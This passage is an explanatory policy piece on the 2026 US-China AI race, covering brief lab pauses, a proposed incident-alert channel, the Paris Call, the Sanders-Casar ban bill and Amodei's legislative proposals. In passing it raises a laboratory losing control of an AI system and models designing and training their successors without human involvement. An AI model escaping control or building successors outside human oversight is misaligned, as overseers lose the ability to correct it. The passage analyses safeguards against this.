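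Read strictly, the race models would not predict these pauses, since a company that stops alone falls behind. But the pauses were short. OpenAI's two totaled less than four weeks, and Anthropic continued most of its research during its delay. The pauses were well within the American lead over China, so they don't show what a company would do if safety required it to fall behind.

Financial pressure also discourages a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimated in July that roughly 40% of the stock market depended on the story of AI's success. Some OpenAI staff want a slowdown anyway. Leo Gao, a technical employee there, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and called on developers to coordinate.

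### Attempts to change the incentives

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Trump and Xi agreed to the alert system at the White House later that month, though Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

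*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected a wider dialogue on "super intelligence" to advance when the two presidents met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Officials would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and discuss how to keep people in charge of them. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither side committed to slowing down.

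Trump and Xi met, and Bessent reported their agreement on military decisions, but it is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue.

The alert channel could still be useful. Players in RAND's exercises struggled to respond to a cyberattack while its source was unknown. A quick and honest message from Beijing might prevent a war in such a crisis. But a government would have to admit to a rival that one of its laboratories had lost control of something, and the rival may not believe it. Regular contact over smaller incidents would make a warning easier to believe.

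Rendall and colleagues also propose joint work on safety, which might succeed even if talks on limits fail. No country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. For a similar reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The leader would lose little by sharing a way to align AI, unless the same method also made the rival's models more useful, which is quite possible.

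Other governments have tried a voluntary declaration. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", The Next Web reported, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and an agreement without several of the main competitors can't require much of its signatories.

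A law would bind every American developer, so none could gain by being less careful than the others. Amodei's November essay proposes one with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also let the government block a dangerous model, including one used only inside the company.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. According to Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and Trump opposes even much weaker regulation. Sanders urged a pause and a ban again in early December. The act would not stop a Chinese developer, so supporters would need either a treaty or good reason to think China would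 not continue alone.

In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Amodei also wants to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement, but he would do it with the waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Both proposals need a clear line between AI systems that help researchers and those that do the research themselves. Anthropic has used models for years to write code that filters data and to make its chips more efficient, and few people would want to ban that. The line would have to fall between those uses and a model that designs and trains its successor by itself, and each new coding agent moves the companies' ordinary work closer to the second case.
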